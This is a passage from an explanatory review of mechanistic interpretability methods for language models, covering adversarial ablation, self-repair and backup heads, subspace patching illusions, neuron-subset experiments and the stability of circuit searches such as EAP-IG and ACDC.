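Bushnaq and colleagues compared a circuit more directly with the original model using the prompt "< u , v >". They removed a few subcomponents through which an early attention layer writes its output. In the full model, the probability of the closing bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015. When they removed the same subcomponents from the circuit running alone, the probability stayed at about 1, which made an essential step look unnecessary. When the adversary controlled everything outside the circuit, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the full model's value.

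Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much of the published work on subnetworks has the same problem, because most of it uses no adversary. Drori's findings support this for one pruning method, but it remains a conjecture for the others, since Bushnaq and colleagues tested circuits made from their own subcomponents, on a few prompts in one small model. Random ablation takes less compute than an adversary, but it did not solve the problem for the princess prompt. A 14-part circuit pruned that way still gave "her" a probability below 0.0005 under the adversary.

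### Whether pieces of the weights are working parts

The fact that the subcomponents and the remainder add up to the model's real weights is not by itself evidence that they are real parts of the model. Any matrix can be one piece of $W$ if another piece makes up the difference, just as a weight of 1 can be written as $5 + (-4)$. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every text has its own invented piece, chosen to give the right output on that text alone. Such a decomposition would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the model produces its outputs.

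The ablation tests do much more to rule out such inventions. If only the piece invented for a text counts as important on that text, the output must stay the same when pieces invented for other texts also run, which it generally will not. Splitting a weight of 1 into 5 and $-4$ fails for a similar reason. Removing either piece changes the weight drastically, so both would have to count as important whenever the model uses the weight. Leaving the weight whole therefore better satisfies importance minimality.

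Subcomponents also have an advantage over transcoders, which replace a layer with a different kind of network. A subcomponent always works through the model's own non-linear functions. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the original model's activations and then replaced every MLP at once. At best, the prediction loss rose by 0.18 when each transcoder received the original activations, but by about 3 when each read the output of earlier transcoders. The subcomponents raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in both settings. The transcoders had the lower error in the setting that matched their training, so their accuracy there was a poor guide to their behavior in the other.

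A circuit can still pass the adversarial test without operating in the intact network. In the four-unit network, a circuit containing only the idle backup $h_3$ gives the right answer whatever the adversary does with the other units, because $h_3$ switches on whenever they are missing. Adversarial ablation is good at exposing cancellation, but it does not distinguish a part that produces the answer in the intact network from a backup that would produce it only if other parts were missing.

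Conversely, a part can be active without being important. One subcomponent in the test model responds to most forms of the verb "to be" and similar verbs, but it usually becomes important only after words such as "it" or "there". In those cases, another subcomponent responds to the earlier word, and together the two direct the model's attention to that word. Evidence that subcomponents are present together must therefore include their activations as well as their importance scores.

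Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", while the rest of the model kept running. They altered the direction in which it writes to favour the letter "o". As they had predicted, the edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit had some unwanted effects on other text, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer of them. The result is good evidence that this subcomponent has the role they assigned to it. But they picked emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them, so the result gives little indication of how many of the other 10,000 subcomponents have their assigned roles.

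## Interventions on the intact network

Running a circuit alone means overwriting most of the model. In many other experiments, researchers change only a few components and let the rest of the network run. The components they study then receive nearly their usual inputs, and the normalisation divisor stays near its usual value. The idle backup $h_3$ in the four-unit network looks like a perfect circuit in isolation, but removing it from the intact network changes nothing.

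The least invasive experiment changes only the prompt. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small chooses a name by detecting which one occurs twice and suppressing it. If so, repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. They tested this with passages that introduce John and Mary, add a sentence about Mary alone, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The model ranked the wrong name higher on 23.4% of these passages, compared with 0.7% of ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence does not by itself cause the errors.

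This experiment used no artificial activations. The result supports the claim that the intact model relies on detecting repetition, but it gives little evidence about which heads are responsible. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the published circuit does not cover. Researchers have to intervene on particular heads to test them, and the rest of the network may respond to the change.

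### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads together to check whether they had missed any others that did the same job. To their surprise, the logit gap between the right and wrong names fell by only 5%. Yet when they had altered any one of the three using path patching, which holds the other heads fixed, the gap had fallen sharply. Path patching measures how much a head contributes directly to the answer in the intact run, whereas removal measures how much worse the model does once later heads have changed their outputs as a result.

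They then looked for the heads with the largest direct effect on the answer after the removal, and named the top eight backup name movers. Most of the eight were already doing something similar in the intact model, although the name suggests heads that stay idle until something fails. Four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to track and copy the subjects of clauses. These heads are therefore less like $h_3$ than their name implies. Some could belong in an explanation that meets the copresence condition, if it describes what they do before the removal.

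Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Dropout may encourage this behaviour, known as self-repair, but it can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, also found it in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model trained without dropout. Using factual prompts, they compared how much each layer's output directly raised the answer's logit with how far the logit fell when they replaced that output with one from another prompt. The two measures would agree if no other layer responded, but they often differed, because removing one attention layer led a later one to contribute more.

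Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from models of several families and sizes. They used general training text instead of a single task. Suppose that removing a head takes away a direct contribution of 2 to a logit, but the logit falls by only 0.5. The rest of the model has then made up the difference:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -0.5 - (-2) = 1.5$$

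Rushing and Nanda found that repair was usually incomplete but varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes exceeded the original loss. Researchers therefore cannot correct an ablation score by multiplying it by a fixed factor.

Part of the repair came from normalisation. Removing a head can shorten the residual stream vector, so the final division magnifies what remains, as in the earlier example with two heads. Rushing and Nanda found that this effect could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect. Another part came from small sets of neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and cancel less when that output is missing. Neither process requires a dedicated backup component.

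### Causes that ablation misses

If two components are both active and either would be enough, removing one at a time can miss both. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains how this can happen even when the effects are continuous. Suppose that two neurons each add 2 to the input of a third, whose response flattens out like the tanh function:

$$\tanh(2+2) \approx 0.999, \qquad \tanh(2) \approx 0.964, \qquad \tanh(0) = 0$$

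Removing either of two neurons alone lowers a third neuron's activation by about 3.5%, but removing both lowers it by 100%. A researcher who removed neurons one at a time and ignored effects below 5% would discard both causes.

Mueller treats backup heads as a different problem, because one component's activity keeps another from mattering. According to Mueller, ordinary ablation finds the working component, and the backup appears once the researcher has removed that component. But ablation finds the working component only if the backup does not fully compensate for its loss. Halpern's definition of actual causation avoids this problem by holding the backup at the value it has in the intact network.

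In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model in which several components acted at the same time and were truly redundant. The effects of components that push towards the same result usually add up, so each one makes a measurable difference. The problem may therefore be less common than the philosophical examples suggest. However, Mueller warns against accepting even a few missed causes, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would bias the explanations.

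Ablation can also miss the components that build an intermediate result. Mueller borrows an example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, a component can strongly affect a second one that strongly affects the output, even though removing the first barely changes the output.

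One such gap appeared in a circuit that Marks and colleagues (2024) found in Pythia-70M, a small language model, for continuing a numbered list with "4". The circuit contained a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but showed nothing feeding into it. Mueller repeated the search to find what affected this feature instead of the final answer. The new graph ran from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. A parallel route detected the commas in such lists. The original search had missed these steps, which explain how the model recognises a sequence.

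This approach can also include irrelevant features. Mueller's search found features for numbered citations, which may have appeared only because the sample texts contained many such citations. Mueller recommends using varied texts to filter out such features, and greedy searches to find groups of redundant components. Another proposal is to test each component by removing it when it is active and activating it when it is not.

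### AND, OR and adder gates

Using both noising and denoising also helps to show how components combine. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run, and denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda had pointed out that noising misses components that can substitute for each other, while denoising misses components that work only together. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this difference to sort a circuit's connections into three kinds of gate, which are patterns in how one component responds to the several components that feed into it.

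| Gate | Remove one input from a clean run | Restore one input in a corrupted run | Search that finds the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Large effect | Little effect | Noising |
| OR | Little effect | Large effect | Denoising |
| Adder | Partial effect | Partial effect | Both |

Some researchers run both a noising search and a denoising search and compare the results. A connection that only noising finds counts as part of an AND gate, one that only denoising finds counts as part of an OR gate, and one that both find counts as part of an adder.

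To check these labels, they removed one or two inputs to the same component in GPT-2 small during the indirect-object task. Removing two inputs to an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one, which makes sense if losing either one disables the gate. Removing two inputs to an adder did considerably more damage than removing one. Removing a single input to an OR gate had little effect, but this was almost guaranteed, because the noising search had left out those inputs because they had little effect.

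The gates were also consistent with the roles of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Inputs to an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same role, as expected if these heads back each other up, while those to an AND gate usually came from heads with different roles. Adders contributed the most to the output, which agrees with Mueller's remark that causes in a network tend to add up.

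A connection's label depends partly on where each search stops. If a connection has a moderate effect in both directions, but the denoising search keeps fewer connections than the noising search and leaves this one out, the method will label it AND instead of adder. Chen, Zhu and colleagues reduce the problem by making both searches keep about the same number of connections. Even so, one search method found roughly equal numbers of the three kinds and another found mostly adders, so the proportions may reflect the search method more than GPT-2 small.

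An OR gate's inputs can both be active at once, or one can be working while the other is dormant. In the four-unit network, denoising separates the working units from the dormant one. In a real model, researchers still need to record activations in the intact run, because a backup head may be partly active before anything fails.

### Activating a dormant pathway

Forcing a component to become active can make an unused pathway look like part of the normal mechanism. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can happen even when researchers copy values from real inputs. They studied subspace patching, which copies only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. If $a_b$ is the activation in the run being changed, $a_s$ the activation in the run being copied and $v$ a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

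$$a' = a_b + (v\cdot a_s - v\cdot a_b)\,v.$$

Consider two perpendicular directions in the same layer. The value along $u$ differs by $d$ between the two inputs, but no later component reads it. The value along $w$ affects the output, but is the same on both inputs, so $w$ is a dormant pathway for whatever distinguishes them. Now let $v$ lie between them, at an angle $\theta$ from $u$, so that $v = \cos\theta\,u + \sin\theta\,w$. Since the two activations differ only by $d$ along $u$, patching gives

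$$a' = a_b + d\cos^2\theta\,u + d\cos\theta\sin\theta\,w.$$

Patching along $u$ alone ($\theta = 0$) changes only a value that the network ignores, and patching along $w$ alone ($\theta = 90°$) changes nothing. But patching at 45 degrees shifts the value along $w$ by $d/2$, the largest shift possible. The output can then change as if the layer had been carrying the information, even though the value along $w$ is the same in both intact runs. The parasite features described earlier have the same geometry. A search for the direction with the greatest effect on the output will favour mixtures of $u$ and $w$ if nothing penalises them.

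Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small. Patching along it seemed to transfer information about which name came first in an indirect-object sentence. But replacing the layer's whole activation had little effect, which would be strange if the layer carried that information to the output. When they patched only along the part of the direction that can change the layer's output, most of the effect disappeared. A direction they had found in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same test.

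In *A Reply to Makelov et al.* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations. The test could therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. Wu and colleagues also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

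An unread part does not in itself make a direction faulty. Suppose two neurons both equal the input $x$ and later layers read only the first. The direction halfway between the two neurons has an unread part, but patching along it from an input of 1 into an input of 0 changes the pair from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, which is the pair the network produces on the input 1. In the dormant case, patching gives $w$ a value that it has on neither input. This comparison between forced and natural values is the matching condition that Craver and colleagues require of experiments in biology. Researchers can apply it whichever side is right about the word "illusion".

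### The Lion King neurons

The same questions apply to small groups of neurons as to heads and directions. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most individual neurons in modern language models are understandable without a separate tool to untangle them. One example uses a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar", the villain who killed Simba's father. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons related to the film from the language model Qwen3-32B, the model answered "Simba" instead, and its probability for "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

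The control with random neurons shows that removing just any 18 neurons does not produce the effect. It does not show whether all 18 selected neurons were necessary, whether a different group could have done the same, or whether the group contained anything specific to the riddle. Ömer Tekin Yavuz examined these questions in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, using smaller models and different neurons. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and intervened on all $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets of them. Méloux and colleagues had listed every explanation in toy networks. Yavuz's count could also be exhaustive because it covered only the selected neurons.

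The score is based on the margin, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen alternative. If the margin is $m_0$ in the intact run and $m(S)$ after an intervention on the subset $S$, the effect is

$$\Delta(S) = m_0 - m(S).$$

When $\Delta(S)$ exceeds $m_0$, the margin becomes negative and the model prefers the alternative, which Yavuz counts as a flip. To choose the 12 neurons, Yavuz estimated every candidate's effect from gradients and measured the effects of individual neurons directly, then took the six with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimate. All interventions changed activations only at the prompt's last token.

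### Twelve neurons that seem to know capitals

Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Setting 12 neurons chosen from these questions to zero lowered the margin between the two options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it. The effects of the individual neurons added up almost exactly to the effect of the group. The effect also carried over to new wordings, and zeroing the same neurons lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

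By the usual standards, this would be good evidence that the neurons help to recall capitals. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the margin changed by 1% or less, whether or not the other question had the same correct letter. Replacing the activations with an average over other capital questions also had almost no effect.

The activations explain why. They had a median size of 2.53 but typically differed by only 0.12 from their average on other questions. Zeroing a neuron therefore moved it about 20 times further than replacing its value did. If the effect is proportional to the size of the change, a replacement should alter the margin by at most about

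$$27\% \times \frac{0.12}{2.53} \approx 1.3\%,$$

which is close to what Yavuz found. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal on which the answer depends, but there is no evidence that they carry anything about Paris in particular.

A constant signal also explains the other apparent successes. The group works on new questions because its activations are nearly the same on every question. One neuron had the largest effect on all ten original questions, both before and after Yavuz swapped the two options. This would be surprising if the neuron stored a particular capital. The group also had many alternative subsets. On eight of the ten questions, two subsets with no neurons in common each produced at least half of the full group's effect.

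### Patching the first step of a two-step question

The alternative answer in the capital questions was just the other letter. For a better test, Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions where the intermediate answer could also be given as the final answer. Yavuz calls the intermediate answer the bridge. "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" leads first to Simba and then to Scar. Other questions asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is (France, then Paris) or the country where the painter of the Mona Lisa was born (Leonardo, then Italy).

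Earlier work gave some reason to expect neurons to encode bridges, the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through MLP neurons and found small sets that encode the state when a model goes from a city to its state to the state's capital. Steering those neurons changed the model's answer.

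Yavuz tested three models with one to two billion parameters. All three answered nearly every single-step question correctly but only about half of the combined ones, often giving the bridge by mistake. Yavuz kept the questions that a model answered correctly at both steps and in combination, with a margin of at least 1. For each of these, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first-step question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"

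| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Model prefers the bridge after patching 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Written answer begins with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Model prefers the bridge after patching 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer, range | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer, median | 4 | 2 | 2 |
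| Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The patch typically lowered the correct answer's logit by 3.7 and raised the bridge's by 4.1. Zeroing a separately chosen group of 12 neurons lowered the correct answer's logit by 5.4 but raised the bridge's by only 2.7. The patch raised the bridge's logit more even though it lowered the correct answer's less, which makes it more likely that the patched neurons carry information about the bridge.

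Part of the effect still came from disruption. When Yavuz copied in activations from an unrelated two-step question, the margin fell by a median of about 85% to 92% of its original size, depending on the model. Copying from the matching first-step question lowered it by 152% to 189%. Unrelated values thus produced very roughly half of the effect or slightly more, so Yavuz does not claim that the neurons encode only the bridge.

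The neurons were also much more specific to their question than those in the capital experiment. Rewording a question barely changed the ranking of the 4,096 subsets. But when Yavuz patched the same 12 neurons in a different two-step question, using activations from that question's own first step, the median drop was only 9% to 18% of the margin. These neurons therefore don't provide a general mechanism for holding the result of a first step.

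### Several ways to flip the same answer

Patching the full group was rarely necessary. In the Lion King question, patching four neurons was enough to make Qwen3-1.7B prefer "Simba", while Llama-3.2-1B needed eight and Gemma-3-1B needed seven. The effect grew smoothly as Yavuz patched more neurons, with no jump once a particular set was complete.

If patching either of two non-overlapping subsets turns "Scar" into "Simba", then with the other neurons at their normal values, the model answers correctly only when both subsets are undisturbed. The subsets are therefore not backups for each other in the way that backup heads are, since the model still answers correctly when either the main heads or their backups are missing.

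Such subsets can arise without any special structure, simply because the neurons' effects add up. Suppose patching any one of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3.5, patching any four neurons flips the answer, and the 12 can be split into three separate groups of four. If the margin is 6.5, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven must overlap. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, but the number of apparently separate circuits changes.

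Yavuz's data fit this pattern. An additive model explained most of the variation between subsets, although combined effects were usually somewhat smaller than the sum of the individual ones. Among the questions that the full group flipped, 13 of the 15 with a margin below 4 had non-overlapping subsets, compared with only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz calls this finding exploratory because the cutoff of 4 came from looking at one model's results.

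*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. This need not conflict with Yavuz's results on small subsets, because Yavuz's models were already prone to answering with the bridge, some margins were small, and the patched values came from a question whose correct answer was the bridge.

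Yavuz lists several other limits. The study is small, and its claims about uniqueness cover only the 12 selected neurons. The selection favoured neurons with strong individual effects, so it may have missed some that matter only in combination. Each question had only one random group for comparison. Interventions at the last token cannot show what happened at earlier tokens, and limited numerical precision in the two-step experiment could hide small interactions.

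Yavuz identified the non-overlapping subsets by their margins and did not check what the model wrote after patching them. For the Lion King question, Yavuz did check the output for four subsets of four neurons each in Qwen3-1.7B. Each subset produced "Simba", but all four contained the same two neurons. None of these experiments tested Goodfire's 18 neurons, and Yavuz does not claim to refute Goodfire's result.

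### Separating content from a constant signal

Yavuz's two experiments suggest which comparisons can distinguish a group that carries information about a question from one that supplies a steady background signal.

| Experiment | Group that supplies a constant signal | Group that carries the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Set the group to zero | Answer weakens | Answer weakens |
| Set random neurons to zero instead | Little change | Little change |
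| Replace the group's values with those from unrelated questions | Little change | Answer weakens |
| Replace the group's values with those from the first-step question | Little change | Answer shifts towards the bridge |

The zeroing and random-neuron tests give the same results for both kinds of group, so even together they cannot distinguish the two. Substituting values from unrelated questions can, but a weaker answer might only mean that the group is sensitive to unfamiliar values. Substituting matched values provides more specific evidence because researchers can predict which answer should replace the original. A stricter test would be to copy values from the Eiffel Tower question into the Lion King question and check whether "France" becomes more likely.

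Supplying a constant signal is still a real function. The 12 neurons in the capital experiment are active in the intact run, and the margin depends on them, so they can meet the copresence condition. But it would be a mistake to say they recall capitals. Wang and colleagues had found zero ablation unreliable for a similar reason. Later components may depend on the average activation of earlier ones, much as they depend on a fixed number built into the network.

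One way to handle constant signals is to supply them separately. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tests every subset of small groups, such as nine neurons involved in adding a plural "-s". It keeps one subset at a time and removes the other neurons, except for those that are always on, so a group is not credited with a background signal that those neurons already provide.

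Whether a component's output looks constant depends on which prompts researchers compare. Every indirect-object sentence repeats a name, so a head that signals the repetition would look constant across those sentences. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences of the same form with three different names, which preserved the grammar but removed the repetition. Yavuz took all the replacement values from other capital questions, so the 12 neurons could still carry the information that the prompt is a question about capitals, or that it offers two options. Testing whether they do would require replacement values from questions on other subjects and in other formats.

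## Whether repeated searches find the same circuit

The experiments described so far test a circuit after a search has found it. Researchers can also repeat the search with different prompts, random seeds, methods or kinds of component. If repeated searches find the same parts, those parts are less likely to be products of one search.

Agreement between searches is informative only if it would be unlikely by chance. Two searches that each pick 30 of 1,000 components at random share about one on average ($30 \times 30 / 1{,}000 = 0.9$), so an overlap of 25 would need another explanation. Both searches might have found the mechanism the network uses, or they might share a bias towards the same components.

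The four-unit network shows how a shared bias works. Suppose a search sets units to zero one at a time and leaves a unit out if the network still gives the right answers without it.

| Order in which the search tries the units | Circuit it returns |
|---|---|
| $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_3$, $h_4$ | $h_3$ |
| $h_4$, $h_3$, $h_1$, $h_2$ | $h_2$ |
| $h_4$, $h_3$, $h_2$, $h_1$ | $h_1$ |

Every search that uses the order in the top row will find $h_3$, the backup that is idle whenever the network is intact. Two searches that use the other orders will find circuits with no parts in common, although $h_1$ and $h_2$ both carry the signal in the intact network. Repeated searches can therefore all agree on the wrong circuit, and when a network has redundant parts, two searches can disagree even though both found active ones.

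The usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number of distinct parts across both. If two circuits have 20 connections each and share 10, the index is $10/30 \approx 0.33$. An index of 0.56 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections.

### Changing the data and the settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, which should come with a measure of uncertainty like any other estimate. They studied edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast approximation to patching every connection in turn. It estimates the effect of a connection $e$ as

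$$\hat S(e) = \left(a_e(x') - a_e(x)\right)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_e}$$

where $a_e$ is the signal on the connection, $x$ and $x'$ are the clean and corrupted prompts, and $m$ is the measure of the output. A common variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Both methods average the scores over many prompts and keep the connections that score highest.

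The scores vary a lot from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues patched every connection in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. With EAP it was often larger than the mean. Averaging reduces this noise, but not always enough to settle which connections are included in the circuit. Suppose two connections have true average effects of 1 and 0.95, each with a standard deviation equal to its mean. In independent samples of 100 prompts, the weaker one will score higher more than a third of the time.

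To see how much this matters, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts by sampling with replacement (bootstrapping) and repeated the EAP-IG search on each, for up to three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average Jaccard index was 0.56, compared with 0.79 when they generated fresh datasets and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. The lower average for bootstrapping is surprising, because fresh datasets also vary by chance. On the indirect-object task in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment but on only 15% with fresh datasets, so the two experiments may have differed in more than the source of their prompts.

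Repeated searches can also find much the same circuit even when it matches the model poorly. For subject–verb agreement, the search found the same circuit in GPT-2 small on every resample, and that circuit gave a different answer from the model on only 8% of prompts. The Llama circuits for this task were fairly stable too, with an index of 0.66 to 0.69, but their answers differed from the model's on 75% to 80% of prompts.

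In some cases, changing the settings affected the circuit more than changing the data did. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 connections for the greater-than task, with only three connections in common. The circuits disagreed with the model on 20% and 19% of prompts, so there is little reason to prefer either on accuracy.

However, the searches were far from random. Méloux and colleagues found 330 greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small under varied settings, and together these circuits used only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections. Seven of the 464 appeared in more than 70% of the circuits, and roughly half appeared in fewer than 10%. This pattern would fit a stable core with interchangeable connections around it, and the researchers suggest that an index that weights important connections more heavily might reveal such a core.

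They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They also caution that instability does not prove that several explanations are equally good, since some of it may come from small samples or from the approximation. More data or exact patching could reduce this variation, but would not remove a tie between equally good explanations.

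### What a ranking of methods leaves out

EAP-IG is not a weak method by the field's usual standard. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, ranked one version of it best on average at finding circuits. They score a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ by

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit that matches the full network scores 1. Each method produces circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and its final score is the area between the curve of $f$ and the value 1, so lower is better.

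On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a method that learns which connections to mask all scored 0.03, while random circuits scored 0.75. The ranking does not depend on whether the four methods chose the same connections. The comparison also does not test whether a method would choose the same connections from another sample, or whether those connections matter more for this task than for others.

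The benchmark includes one network with a planted circuit, where a method's score is the chance that it ranks a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it. Exact patching scored 0.28 on this network, below the 0.44 of random scoring, though it had the best score on GPT-2 small. Because exact patching is slow, it was run on fewer prompts than the other methods, which may explain part of the failure. Even so, a method that ranks well by behaviour in one network can do badly at recovering the circuit in another.

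### Components that recur on every task

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) say a circuit should also be consistent, meaning that the same parts matter on different examples of a task, and specific, meaning that those parts matter more for this task than for others. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects and school science questions.

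For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of components with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the components kept for at least half the prompts. They did this for attention heads and whole MLP layers, then again for single MLP neurons. They also compared EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), which computes the gradient differently. To measure specificity, they set a task's circuit to zero and recorded how much accuracy the task lost, then subtracted the average accuracy the same task lost when they removed the other tasks' circuits instead.

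| Measure | Heads and layers, EAP-IG | Heads and layers, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Repeated searches find the same circuits of heads and layers, but these circuits are hardly specific. Circuits of neurons are specific, but hardly any of them turn up again when the search is repeated. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave the same pattern.

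The high agreement on heads and layers is partly a result of how few MLP layers there are. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP layers, of which 26 are MLP layers, and EAP-IG filled almost all of the 24 places in each circuit with MLP layers. Any two sets of 24 drawn from the same 26 must share at least 22, so their Jaccard index is at least $22/26 \approx 0.85$. The circuits for different tasks in the two Gemma models overlapped by 0.83 and 0.88, about the same as if MLP layers had been chosen at random. Overlap was lower in the Llama and Qwen models, at 0.45 to 0.49, where heads made up more of the circuits.

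These MLP layers matter, since removing most of them harms every task, but listing them explains little about addition in particular. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP layers and three heads appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. One of the heads mostly attended to the marker that begins the text. Addition was a partial exception to the general pattern. It lost 95% of its accuracy when the components in its circuit but not in another task's were removed, compared with 25% for the other tasks.

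The choice of method affected which components were found more than the choice of task did. On the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and layers had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. Someone who used only EAP-IG would keep finding many of the same components and could easily mistake an effect of the method for a property of the task.

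Low agreement between neurons is not necessarily a mistake either. Addition problems involve different numbers, and indirect-object sentences different names, so the model may need different neurons for each. Results for the learned features of sparse autoencoders support this. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found 256 features that recurred on at least half of the indirect-object prompts. Removing them left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own highest-scoring features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less probable. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

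### Different connections with the same performance

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied how common the words were. Each prompt lists five words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and the model should continue with the target. They took the words from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixed control, and ran each search on three fresh samples. They did this for five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

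The main search method was ACDC, which tests one connection at a time by replacing its signal with the signal from a corrupted prompt, and removes the connection if the output changes by less than a threshold. Circuits from the same word-frequency band had an average Jaccard index of 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest. The overlap between circuits from different bands was lower by 0.01 to 0.03. This difference was statistically reliable, so word frequency does affect which circuit the search finds, but most of the variation appears even between samples from one band.

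Circuits from the same frequency band had different connections but performed equally well on one another's test prompts. To test whether the differences between bands mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the universal core, the connections found in all five conditions, and added those found in only one. If the added connections were specific to words of a particular frequency, they should have helped mainly on those words. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the benefit carried over. In the smallest model, 81% carried over. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by at most 0.03.

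The universal core alone achieved 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Redundancy could explain this difference. If a task needs $A$ and either $B$ or $C$, some searches will return $A$ and $B$ and others $A$ and $C$. Keeping only what every search finds leaves $A$, which is not enough for the task, but a looser rule can keep enough of the alternatives to work.

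A control experiment showed that the procedure can detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying a word from the prompt or giving an answer memorised in training. Removing attention heads disrupted copying, and removing MLP layers disrupted the memorised answers, confirming that the two rules used different components. ACDC circuits for the same rule had an index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. But this is an easy case because the two rules depend on different types of component. Two mechanisms that share most of their heads could be harder to tell apart.

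The evidence that all the circuits belong to one mechanism is weaker than the evidence that they perform alike. The universal core does contain many of the heads known to copy repeated sequences, including all 25 heads in the largest model that attend from the end of the prompt to the answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues also copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another, and the output followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. But that figure is for the best layer, which was the last layer in two of those models. By then the vector may already contain the answer, so copying it would transfer the answer regardless of how the model had found it.

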